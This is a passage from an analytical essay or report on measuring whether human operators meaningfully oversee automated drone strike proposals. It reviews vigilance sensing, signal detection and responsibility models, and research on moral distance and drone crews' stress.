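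They then tested whether eye movements could predict a single response. For each participant, they trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the data and used it to sort the remaining responses into slow and fast. The best accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If an operator made 50 slow responses and 50 fast ones, and the classifier made equal numbers of mistakes on each, it would correctly flag 28 slow responses, miss 22, and raise 22 false alarms. Even the correct warnings would only indicate slow responses, because the researchers had not measured whether participants were thinking about the autopilot.

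### Pupils and blood oxygen

Pupils widen with mental workload and shrink with fatigue in the studies that Rivas-Vidal and colleagues reviewed. They also respond strongly to light. When an operator switches from dark infrared video to a bright daylight picture, the pupils shrink whether or not the operator is engaged. A control station could correct for the brightness of its displays, but it would have to track which display the operator was looking at.

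Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy to measure the brain's blood supply. A headset shines light through the scalp and skull, and detectors measure how much scatters back. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood absorb the light differently, so the equipment can estimate changes in both. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, so these changes give some indication of mental activity. Idesis and colleagues note that movement disturbs this method less than it disturbs other kinds of brain recording. However, the blood response lags behind the brain activity by several seconds, which is a drawback if the operator has only fifteen seconds. Like EEG, the method can detect increased activity in a brain region but cannot identify what that activity is for.

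### Air traffic controllers and drone operators

Some classifiers have done much better than 56 per cent. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded EEG from professional air traffic controllers supervising highly automated simulations of traffic at Munich airport. (The number of controllers is ten in the abstract and fourteen in the methods section.) Their classifiers distinguished high from low vigilance with up to 84 per cent accuracy.

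The meaning of that figure depends on how the researchers labelled periods of high and low vigilance. They trained the classifiers on a 15-minute session for each controller. They labelled the first five minutes "high vigilance", because they had asked two questions about the traffic to keep the controller alert, and the last five "low vigilance", because the controller had nothing to do. They did not check these labels against whether the controller had missed anything. A classifier could learn to distinguish the early minutes from the late ones by using anything that changes steadily during a session, such as drying electrode gel or a slumping posture.

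One result adds to this doubt. In one of the 45-minute test scenarios, the software adjusted the automation to the controller's measured vigilance to keep vigilance from declining, but the vigilance score still fell from beginning to end. Either the adjustment failed, or the score partly measured the passing of time.

Sebastiani and colleagues included a behavioural check in their laboratory experiment, in which 13 students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. Responses slowed over ten minutes, and lower vigilance scores went with slower responses. The correlation of −0.24 is real but weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation. Beta power at the front of the head rose as the students became less vigilant. The NASA index treats more beta as more engagement, so with frontal electrodes this rise would have pushed the index up as vigilance fell.

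The closest study for armed drones is *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2014). Hypovigilance is low vigilance, and a UCAV is an unmanned combat aerial vehicle. Five people, one a pilot and the rest experienced with flight simulators, carried out six tasks in a simulator while a headset recorded their EEG.

In a hidden Markov model, a person moves between unobservable states, the next state depends only on the present one, and each state makes some signals more likely than others. Choi and colleagues built two models for each participant, one from EEG recorded during difficult tasks and one from EEG recorded during easy tasks. To classify a new stretch of EEG, E, the program calculates how well each model accounts for it, written f(E | normal vigilance) and f(E | low vigilance), and chooses the vigilance level with the larger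 value.

The weakness is again in the labels. The researchers assumed that difficult tasks bring high vigilance and easy tasks low vigilance. They therefore labelled landing, emergency landing and air combat as normal vigilance, and take-off, navigation and missile launch as low vigilance. Under this scheme, an operator who gives total attention to launching a missile is still labelled as having low vilgilance. The researchers reported accuracies above 70 per cent, but a program could reach that level by recognising which task a person was doing. In a preliminary check with two people, the assumption held for only one.

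### From a signal to a state of mind

Experiments usually create a state and then record the signal, but a control station would have to work backwards from the signal to the state. These are different questions with different answers. Imagine an alarm that goes off in 80 per cent of the minutes when an operator is disengaged, and in 30 per cent of the minutes when the operator is engaged but tired, or resting their eyes, or doing something else that affects the EEG. If the operator is disengaged for a tenth of the watch, the chance that an alarm is correct is

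(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 = 0.23.

More than three alarms in four would be false. If the operator were disengaged for half of the watch, the same alarm would be right 73 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore cannot interpret the alarm without some idea of how often operators disengage, which is one of the things they want to use it to measure.

Better sensors help only if researchers can establish the operator's state independently. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues found that EEG and eye tracking together generally classified states more accurately than either alone, reaching 97 per cent accuracy in one small experiment. But seven of the studies in their review used one signal to label the other, for example by treating EEG as the true measure of drowsiness and testing whether the eye data matched it. High agreement in such a study shows that the brain and eyes change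 together, but not that either tracks the operator's attention to the task. Matthews, Kustubayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in brain attention networks*, describe a similar difficulty with the brief brain responses that follow each event in a task. These responses weaken and performance declines over time, but it is hard to link the decline in performance to a loss of efficiency in the brain.

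Models also transfer poorly between people. Choi and colleagues trained a model on the combined data of all five participants, and it was always less accurate than the individual models. A military user could work around this by calibrating the equipment for each operator, as Sebastiani and colleagues did for each controller. They found that electrode positions chosen in the laboratory also worked in the traffic simulation, but only the positions transferred, because they fitted the classifier afresh to each controller.

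It is less clear whether a model works for the same person in a different task or on a different day. Rivas-Vidal and colleagues concluded that the studies had largely not tested generalisability. Expertise may also matter. They describe a study in which fatigue hardly changed how US Air Force pilots scanned their instruments, presumably because the pilots had practised the scan so often. A camera-based system trained on students to detect wandering eyes might therefore classify an exhausted professional as fully alert.

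Even a perfect detector of mental effort would not show what the effort is about. Suppose two operators are wide awake, with a high index and their eyes on the truck. One is comparing the driver with a photograph of the suspect, and the other is rehearsing an argument with the squadron commander. The eye tracker records the same fixations for both, and the EEG may show the same power in each frequency band. The misinformed operator, whose file has the wrong number plate, could also produce these readings.

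## Measuring behavioural engagement and what the veto contributes

A control station can log evidence of behavioural engagement without electrodes. If two operators are watching a truck and only one is comparing the driver with a photograph, the station can record that this operator opened the photograph. It can also log how fast operators respond, how much of the shift they spend working in the software, and which strikes they veto. This evidence is easy to collect, but careful and careless operators can leave much the same record, and most of it doesn't show whether the veto stops wrong strikes.

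### What logs and cameras record

*Response time* is the easiest measure to collect. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours. The software timed how long they took to answer a chat message, set up a search on request, or click a blinking button that offered a new plan. An operator may respond slowly because they are studying the truck or looking at a phone, and quickly because they already know the truck or are clicking without looking. Averages also hide the worst cases. With a 15-second countdown, an operator who takes 2 seconds on each of nine proposals and 32 seconds on the tenth averages 5 seconds but would miss the chance to veto the tenth.

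*Busy time*, or utilisation, is the share of the mission that the operator spends on tasks in the software:

busy time = time spent on tasks / length of the mission

Hart counted the time that people spent planning, setting up searches, identifying targets, approving missile launches, and reading or answering messages. Twenty-four minutes of this in a four-hour watch gives a busy time of 10 per cent. Hart also separated the work that the mission required from work that people created for themselves, such as revising a plan without a prompt. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues acknowledge in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* that the measure leaves out monitoring. An operator who watches the road closely for four hours without entering anything therefore scores zero, while one who keeps making unnecessary changes to the plan scores well.

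*Video coding* covers some of the time that busy time misses. Hart filmed the participants and sorted their time into three attention states:

- *Directed:* the person appears focused on the interface and is doing nothing else.
- *Divided:* the person's eyes are on the screen, but they are also eating, talking or playing a game.
- *Distracted:* the person is paying no attention to the interface, perhaps because they are asleep or reading a book.

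Three raters agreed completely on five of the 30 recordings, which suggests that the rules are clear. But an operator who daydreams while staring at the road counts as directed, and one who scratches an ear while working out where the truck is going counts as divided. Totals also don't show when the lapses happened. Mkrtchyan and colleagues report that the second-best performer in Hart's study was distracted about 45 per cent of the time. Looking away may therefore do little harm if the operator looks back at the right moments.

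*Information requests* before a decision seem closer to judgment. An operator might zoom in, replay the last ten minutes of video or ask another unit about the truck. Hart used a similar measure, counting how often people opened the target identification window without a prompt. But an operator can open the same three files before every decision out of habit, and a colleague who has followed the truck all afternoon may not need any of them. A more informative measure would be whether an operator checks more when a proposal is doubtful than when it is clear.

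*Timed-out decisions* are hard to count under management by exception, because a timeout looks like a deliberate approval in the log unless the software has a separate key for approving. Omitting timeouts makes the operator look better. If an operator vetoes 40 wrong strikes and lets the countdown run out on ten more, the record without timeouts is 40 out of 40 instead of 40 out of 50.

The *rate of agreement* is the share of proposals that the operator approves. A high rate may mean that the operator approves everything or that the automation is usually right, and a low rate may reflect independent judgment or blanket distrust. An analyst can't interpret the rate without knowing which proposals were wrong.

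### Wrong proposals as signals

Signal detection theory makes use of that knowledge. It applies when people must sort events into two kinds using uncertain evidence. Here, a wrong proposal is the signal and a veto is the response. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend the theory for studying how well people detect AI systems' errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and lists reasons a person might miss the evidence: poor displays, too little time, and failings in attention, motivation or training.

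A veto of a wrong strike is a *hit*, and a veto of a right strike is a *false alarm*. The term "hit" is confusing here because it refers to a strike that does not happen. The hit rate is the share of wrong strikes that the operator vetoes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right strikes vetoed.

Suppose the automation proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrong. Operator A approves all 1,000. Operator B vetoes 40 of the wrong strikes and 38 of the right ones. Operator C also vetoes 78 strikes, but picks them at random.

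| Operator | Vetoes of the 50 wrong strikes | Vetoes of the 950 right strikes | Agreement with the automation | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95.0% |
| B | 40 | 38 | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| C | 4 | 74 | 92.2% | 88.0% |

Agreement is the same for B and C, although B catches ten times as many wrong strikes. A and B differ little in accuracy, although A lets 40 more wrong strikes go ahead. A is right 95 per cent of the time without looking, because 95 per cent of the proposals are right. Stopping 40 wrong strikes barely raises B's accuracy, because the measure treats B's 38 mistaken vetoes as equally bad.

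Signal detection theory replaces the single percentage with two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the operator tells wrong proposals from right ones. The *criterion*, c, is how readily the operator vetoes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

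The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Operator B has a hit rate of 40/50 = 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 38/950 = 0.04. The corresponding z values are 0.84 and −1.75, so

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.75) = 2.59

c = −[0.84 + (−1.75)] / 2 ≈ 0.45

The formulas assume that each proposal arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator. Wrong proposals arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because a correct proposal can look suspicious and a wrong one can look routine. The distance between the two averages is d′. The operator vetoes anything above a certain level of suspicion, and c is how far that level lies above the midpoint between the averages, so a positive c means reluctance to veto. B is good at telling the two kinds of proposal apart but leans slightly towards approval. C's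 d′ is about zero.

Operator A's rates are both zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formulas give no answer. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers set d′ to 0 in such cases, which is the right score for someone who never looked. But a common correction replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. For A, this gives rates of 0.5/50 and 0.5/950, and a d′ of about 0.95. A appears sensitive only because there are fewer wrong proposals than right ones. An analyst who doesn't check the raw counts behind the software's output could conclude that A has some ability to spot wrong targets.

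Separating sensitivity (d′) from criterion (c) helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed. Remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults. In a control station, a sharper picture might help an operator with low sensitivity but do little for one who sees the problem and is afraid to refuse.

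It also shows what happens when a commander rewards accuracy. With the same sensitivity, B could raise the share of correct decisions to about 97 per cent by demanding much stronger evidence before each veto. B would then stop only about 7 right strikes, but also only about 28 wrong ones, so 12 more wrong strikes would go ahead than under B's original criterion. The original criterion is the best choice for someone who considers a wrongful strike about six times as bad as a wrongful veto. Whether six is the right number is a moral and military judgment that the theory can't settle.

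The theory has two further limits. First, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both groups of proposals follow bell curves of equal width. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, yes-or-no decisions can't test this, but ratings can, so an experimenter could ask operators to rate how suspicious each proposal looks. Second, someone has to define "wrong". Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair decisions by AI systems, which researchers can't count until they choose a standard of fairness. A proposal to strike a real fighter beside a crowded market may identify the target correctly but still be wrong because it endangers civilians. Changing the definition could therefore change B's d′ even if B behaved the same way.

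### How much of the outcome comes from the human

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to calculate how much of an outcome comes from the human and how much from the automation. They use *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the outcome, p(z) is the probability of each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if it is as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

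In their main example, a weapon classifies each object as a target or not, and the operator then decides whether to strike it. If Y is the automation's classification and Z is whether the strike happens, the human share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the strike once the classification is known. A score of 0 means the classification completely determines what happens, and a score of 1 means it has no influence.

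For Operator A's 1,000 proposals, the answer is 0/0. Every proposal leads to a strike, so there is no uncertainty to divide up. The calculation has to include the objects that the automation rejected. Suppose it examined 10,000 objects, proposed strikes on 1,000 and left the rest alone. A tenth of the objects are struck, which gives H(Z) = 0.469 bits. Anyone who knows the classification can predict every one of these strikes, so H(Z|Y) = 0 and

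Resp(Z) = 0 / 0.469 = 0

That fits the case, since a weight resting on the "approve" key would have had the same effect as Operator A.

For Operator B, the same calculation gives 0.0395/0.444, or about 9 per cent. It gives the same figure for Operator C, who vetoed at random. The formula takes no account of which targets were wrong, so it measures the operator's influence rather than judgment. An operator who tossed a coin over every proposal would score 35 per cent, nearly four times as much as B. The score also depends on which objects are included. Among the 1,000 proposals alone, the automation's classification never varies, so it cannot explain why some strikes happened and others did not. B, C and the coin-tosser would then all score 100 per cent.

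Douer and Meyer calculated what the share would be for an operator who makes the best possible use of the automation. In their example, the share falls below 20 per cent when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the automation is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is between about 40 and 80 per cent. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This is a good argument against treating Operator A as a safeguard. But a veto can be useful even when the operator's share is small. Operator B has a share of only 9 per cent but stops four-fifths of the wrong strikes.

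These predictions depend on the strong assumptions that the operator knows how reliable the automation is, weighs all the evidence rationally and has information independent of the automation's. The last assumption fails if both rely on the same intelligence file. The basic version also assumes that the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree sharply, the operator should rely less on the automation, and the human share rises. The model assumes that operators' performance stays constant, with no learning or fatigue, which is doubtful over a three-hour watch. It also ignores time, so management by consent and management by exception can receive the same score, although inattention has opposite effects under the two rules.

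Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students judged from a rectangle's height whether a factory item was faulty, while a red or green square showed the automation's classification. The researchers set each student's sensitivity to either 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the heights of good and faulty items overlapped. Every student worked with both a weak and a strong version of the automation.

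| Student's d′ | Automation's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted well except when students with low sensitivity worked with strong automation. These students overestimated their ability and contributed nearly four times as much as predicted, which made the decisions worse. Their combined d′ with the automation was 2.0, below the automation's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square every time.

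In this experiment and a second one with 30 students, the predictions correlated strongly with the measured shares and with how much the students felt they had contributed. But the researchers scored blocks of only 50 trials, kept short to avoid fatigue. The results therefore support the model for brief, repetitive judgments with immediate feedback, whereas an operator watching a road doesn't have that repetition or feedback.

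A measure that included the quality of the outcome would avoid giving credit for random vetoes. One approach, proposed in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), starts from an unwanted outcome, such as an incorrect decision, and defines how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative, with a discount for cost. Applying this to strikes would mean comparing what happened under Operator B with what would have happened if B had approved everything. Someone would still need to know which strikes were wrong.

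### Why real strikes seldom yield these figures

After a strike, investigators may learn who was in the truck, but if the operator vetoes the strike, the truck drives on and often nobody finds out whether the operator was right. The military may therefore have some information about approved strikes but almost none about correct vetoes (hits) and mistaken ones (false alarms). In Operator B's case, investigators would find that 10 of the 922 strikes that went ahead, or 1.1 per cent, were wrong. They could not tell whether B had vetoed most of the software's errors or had approved every strike proposed by software that was wrong only 1.1 per cent of the time.

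Wrong proposals may also be too rare to give a precise hit rate. If an operator receives one proposal per shift and 5 per cent are wrong, 100 shifts will produce about five wrong proposals. If the operator vetoes four of them, the hit rate is again 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99 per cent. With B's false-alarm rate, d′ could be from about 1.2 to 4.3, a range that includes both poor and excellent judges of targets. Over 100 shifts the operator will also have gained experience, and a software update may have changed the automation. Pooling several operators gives larger numbers, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise it only for people with similar sensitivity and criteria, and the analyst is still trying to measure both. Experimenters can avoid the problem by planting test targets whose true identity they know.

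An inquiry usually concerns a single strike, for which Resp(Z) cannot be calculated. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) offer two other measures for such cases. One is how much of the information behind the decision came from the human, and the other is how reasonable the decision was at the time. In their example, a fifth of all objects are genuine signals, and the automation reports an object as a signal. The probability that the report is correct is 72 per cent given only the report, 1 per cent given only the human's own observation, and 8 per cent given both. The human rejects the report, but the signal turns out to be real. By these measures, the human supplied 79 per cent of the information, and the decision was fully reasonable even though it was wrong.

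An inquiry into a strike could use this distinction between bad judgment and bad luck. But to draw it, investigators would need to know how common real targets were, how often the automation was wrong, and how strongly the operator's own view of the truck suggested that it was or wasn't a target. The log might contain the video the operator saw, but the first two figures depend on the same missing facts about past targets.

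## Conative engagement: motivation and moral feeling at a distance

Taylor thought it also mattered whether an operator cares who is in the truck, although neither the operator's d′ nor a share of responsibility depends on it. Taylor drew on Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who had commanded British forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and explained his doubts about fighting from a distance in a 2005 article in the *RUSI Journal*, a British defence journal.

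### Burridge's argument

In Taylor's version of the argument, sound judgment about lethal force requires a feel for the "granularity of the battle-space", which distance and screens take away. Operators who lack this feel may become careless or cruel, like a "playground bully".

"Granularity" could simply mean fine detail, such as which house the driver came from and whether the market is open today. A good camera and a long watch can supply much of that. But Burridge also wanted "someone feeling the texture of what is going on", which a camera may not supply. In the same statement, which Draper and colleagues quote, he warned that robotic warfare weakens "emotional connectivity with the battlespace". Part of his concern was strategic, because he believed armed forces need this connection to win over the local population. That could be true even if remote operators never struck a wrong target,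 so it doesn't show that distance harms their judgment.

Burridge also predicted that international law would not accept combat drones "controlled from 10 time zones away". But a Royal Air Force crew was working across a ten-hour time difference in the summer of 2016, when a researcher writing in The Psychologist sat with them in Nevada as they flew a Reaper over Iraq.

Carelessness and cruelty are different failures. A careless operator has too little motivation to examine the truck, whereas a cruel one may examine it closely and enjoy the result. The bully is also an odd image for the effects of distance, because a playground bully stands next to the victim and can see the tears. The bully resembles a drone operator in that nobody is likely to hit back. If the danger comes from this lack of retaliation, sharper cameras won't remove it, and neither will moving the control station closer,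 unless the move puts the operator within the enemy's reach.

The "morality of altitude" is the same worry applied to height, that a crew flying high enough to be safe may be too high to see, or feel, what its bombs do. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences. Critics objected that this protected aircrews at the expense of civilians, whom the crews could not easily tell from soldiers. A remote control station makes the crew as safe as it can be, but it need not make the view worse, since the camera can zoom in and stay for hours. Researchers still need to test whether distance dulls feeling even when the picture is good.

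### Killing ladybugs by remote control

Because experimenters can't ask people to kill each other, the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used ladybugs. Their 2017 experiment involved 317 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Each student received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up but actually left them unharmed. The researchers asked the students to kill at least two, to give the machine a fair test, and let them decide how many more to kill. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room over a video link.

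Students in the other room killed more, but it made no significant difference whether the researchers had told them the machine was nearby or across the country. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), the university's own account, adds that students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions about it.

Rutchick also took part in a replication, *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), which analysed data from 205 students after excluding ten who didn't believe the ladybugs were dying. The students rated their feelings and sense of distance on nine-point scales.

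| Measure | Same room | Different room | Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ladybugs killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | 0.18 (−0.09 to 0.46) |
| Negative feeling | 5.91 | 5.06 | 0.42 (0.14 to 0.70) |
| Felt distance | 4.17 | 5.12 | 0.59 (0.30 to 0.87) |

In the replication, remoteness clearly reduced negative feeling, but the difference in killing could have been due to chance. The 2017 experiment had found a significant difference in killing but not in negative feeling. Both effects were in the same direction in both experiments, and the replication was too small to reliably detect a slight change in killing. On this evidence, acting through a screen makes killing feel somewhat less bad and may slightly increase how much people kill.

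Katz and colleagues also fitted a model in which remoteness reduces negative feeling, and less negative feeling leads to more killing. Being in another room lowered negative feeling by 0.85 points, and each one-point drop was associated with 0.71 more ladybugs killed. The product is 0.6 of a ladybug, essentially the whole difference between the groups. But the researchers assigned only the room at random. The students rated their feelings afterwards, and someone who cares little about insects would both kill more and feel less troubled in either room. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the order of feeling and killing is unclear.

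They warn against assuming that killing insects in a laboratory involves the same psychology as killing in war. The ladybugs also differ from the truck because no ladybug was a wrong target. The experiments measured people's willingness to kill, which resembles an operator's criterion, but could not measure sensitivity.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience research of the 1960s, an authority instructed participants to hurt another person. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) recounts that participants were less willing to obey when the victim was physically closer. If the same holds for operators, distance could make it harder to refuse a commander who wants a strike.

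Petras and colleagues had fifteen volunteers shoot soldiers who appeared for one second in a virtual desert, and hold fire when the figure was a civilian. In some blocks the figures stood about two metres away, and in others the volunteers looked down on them from a greater distance. Another fifteen people saw the same figures but only had to spot the soldiers. Among the shooters, alpha power was higher in the distant view, which the researchers interpret as lower arousal and "reduced moral engagement". Among the spotters, the view made no significant difference.

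The moral interpretation goes further than the data. Only the shooting group heard gunshots and saw bodies fall, so the noise and animation may have made the close view more arousing for them. The researchers had originally focused on a different brain response as their sign of moral conflict. It was larger in the close view whether people were shooting or spotting, so it provided no evidence of a conflict specific to shooting. People also performed similarly in both views, firing after an average of 546 milliseconds in the close view and 552 in the distant one, and making mistakes in fewer than 4 per cent of trials in each.

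### What drone crews feel

Crews who have killed people from a control station describe strong feelings. In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, Lee (2019) quotes someone who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper and was surprised that "the body's reactions are the same": a dry mouth, hair standing up on the neck, a sick feeling in the stomach. A sensor operator told Lee about watching a prisoner's beheading and being unable to intervene.

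The work requires crews to keep watching their targets. Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who studied these crews, explains that the sensor operator holds the camera on the target while the weapon is in flight, and may also have to guide it with a laser. The aircraft may then stay so that the crew can watch what follows. A crew member quoted in The Psychologist described seeing a man play with his children and help his wife, and then, after the strike, seeing the family's reaction when others brought them his body. The article uses such accounts to dispute the psychologist Albert Bandura's argument that distance helps people disengage morally from the harm they do.

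About 74 per cent of the pilots Campo interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike from a control station, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The figure was similar regardless of their previous job or whether they had deployed to combat. All the pilots said the work was not like a game, but the interviewer was an officer from Air Force headquarters, so any pilot who disagreed had good reason not to say so.

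The evidence from surveys of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is more mixed. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, and 4.3 per cent reported a pattern of moderate to extreme symptoms. The rate among troops returning from deployment is 10 to 18 per cent, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014). Deployed troops also come under fire, and fear for one's own life is a common cause of PTSD, so the operators' lower rate does not show that they cared less about killing.

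Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, found that drone operators were 34 per cent less likely than other soldiers to be diagnosed with PTSD, but also 35 per cent less likely to be screened for it. Among soldiers who completed the screening questionnaire, drone operators' scores did not differ significantly from those of other soldiers. The lower diagnosis rate may therefore be partly due to less screening.

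A later Air Force study is more informative about moral feeling because crews were asked what had happened on the screen. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covered 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event remotely, of whom 6.15 per cent (about 44 people) met the symptom criteria for PTSD. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), the number of events in which bystanders died predicted symptoms, as did a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death. People indifferent to what they saw would be unlikely to show this pattern. Working 51 hours a week or more also raised the odds, so fatigue contributes too.

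*The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports more stress among experienced operators than newer ones, the opposite of what we would expect if distance slowly numbed them. Among the 41 Israeli operators studied, those with more than three years in the job averaged 3.17 on a stress scale, compared with 0.25 for newer operators. Average depression and anxiety scores were below the clinical cut-offs, and nobody appeared to have PTSD. Only eight of the newer operators completed the stress scale. The job also becomes more demanding with seniority, so the difference may reflect burnout instead of accumulated moral distress.

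*Moral injury* is closer to what worried Burridge. It is the guilt, shame or turmoil that can follow when people violate their own moral beliefs, or think they have. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, argue that it is central to drone operators' distress, and that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt than crews who only watch. Both ideas are plausible, but the review supports them poorly. It cites, among its sources on moral injury in drone operators, a study of inpatients at a hospital in Ethiopia. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a study of moral injury, PTSD and burnout among remote crews, which may provide better evidence.

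### Far away and familiar

The ladybug experiments and the crews' accounts can both be right. The only planned difference between the experimental groups was the screen, and participants had no time to become familiar with an insect, whereas a Reaper crew may watch one man for weeks. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* describes crews forming a remote bond with their targets over days, months or even years. Williams uses the title phrase of *Distant Intimacy* for this relationship. A screen could dull feeling while long familiarity restores or even heightens it.

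Felt distance seems to matter more than physical distance. Students who believed the machine was across the country behaved much like those who believed it was close by, and in the replication, felt distance helped to explain the drop in negative feeling. A crew in Nevada could feel closer to a family in Iraq than a bomber pilot flying overhead does.

This matters as operators move from flying an aircraft to vetoing its strikes. A supervisor with five aircraft, who first sees the truck when the software draws a box around it, is as distant as the operator who has followed it since morning but lacks that operator's familiarity with the target. If automation also holds the camera on the target and moves the aircraft to its next task after the strike, the supervisor may never see the man's children. Burridge's fear may therefore be exaggerated for today's Reaper crews but reasonable for the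 single operator of a mixed fleet. Interviews with Reaper crews can't settle the point, because these crews do a different job.

The comparison with other ways of killing is also weak. Most crew members have never carried out a close-range strike, so they cannot compare the two, and only one person told Lee that the body reacts in the same way. People who felt nothing may also be less inclined to talk about it, and those who felt too much may have left.

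### Whether more feeling means better judgment

According to C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015), Campo found 22 cases in which pilots were authorised to fire but held back because they thought that the situation did not call for a strike or that a strike would cause too much collateral damage. Campo saw this as evidence that crews do more than follow orders. The refusals count against the picture of the remote operator as a bully, but the total number of authorised strikes is missing, as is any check on whether the refusals were right. A cold but careful pilot applying the rules on collateral damage might have made the same 22 decisions.

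Feelings can also make an operator more willing to strike. One crew member Lee quotes did not take life easily, but felt secure knowing that killing an insurgent might save another soldier. An operator who has just watched a beheading may have strong feelings, most of which would push towards approving the next proposal. Burridge's "emotional connectivity" is with the people on the ground, but a crew may feel more connected to the friendly troops they hear over the radio.

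Signal detection theory can show how such feelings might affect decisions. Suppose a feeling shifts the criterion of Operator B, from the earlier example, by 0.5 in either direction but leaves sensitivity unchanged.

| B's state of mind | Criterion | Wrong strikes stopped, of 50 | Right strikes stopped, of 950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathy for the people near the truck | −0.05 | 46 | 100 |
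| As before | 0.45 | 40 | 38 |
| Anger, or fear for friendly troops | 0.95 | 32 | 12 |

Sympathy saves six more groups of people from a wrongful strike, but it also prevents 62 more lawful strikes. B does not become better at recognising a wrong target in either case.

Feeling would improve B's sensitivity only if it changed what B does before deciding, for example by making B spend the last five seconds zooming in on the driver. Strong feeling could also reduce sensitivity, as with the operator who looked away from the screen. The closest experimental evidence is from Petras and colleagues. Their volunteers made few mistakes in either view, but they had to tell soldiers in uniform from civilians in jeans, which is far easier than telling a fighter from a mechanic.

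### A questionnaire from Dundee

Psychologists often measure motivation during a task with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which people complete before and after the task. It yields scores for task engagement, distress and worry. The task engagement scale combines energy, motivation and concentration. In Taylor's terms, concentration belongs to cognitive engagement and motivation is half of conative engagement, while energy is closer to arousal. An exhausted but motivated operator could therefore get the same score as a rested but unmotivated one.

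Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, gave a short version of the questionnaire to people who each supervised several simulated aircraft. Automation helped them with tasks that included analysing images and authorising weapon release. Lin varied the level of automation and how often other events demanded attention. Frequent events increased distress and workload. The level of automation affected how much people relied on it, but not their workload.

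Conscientious people reported more engagement and performed better when demands were high, which is some reason to think the scale measures the will to do a task well. The result is less informative about a quiet road, where nothing demands the operator's effort and motivation has to come from somewhere else. Also, nobody dies in a simulation, so a participant could treat the weapon task as an absorbing game and truthfully report high energy, motivation and concentration.

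### The feeling of having done it

*Sense of agency* is the feeling of causing an event through one's own action. People asked about it directly may give the answer they think they should, so psychologists also use an indirect measure. A person presses a key, a tone follows after a short delay, and the person estimates the delay. When people cause the tone deliberately, they tend to underestimate the delay. Psychologists call this effect *intentional binding* and take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

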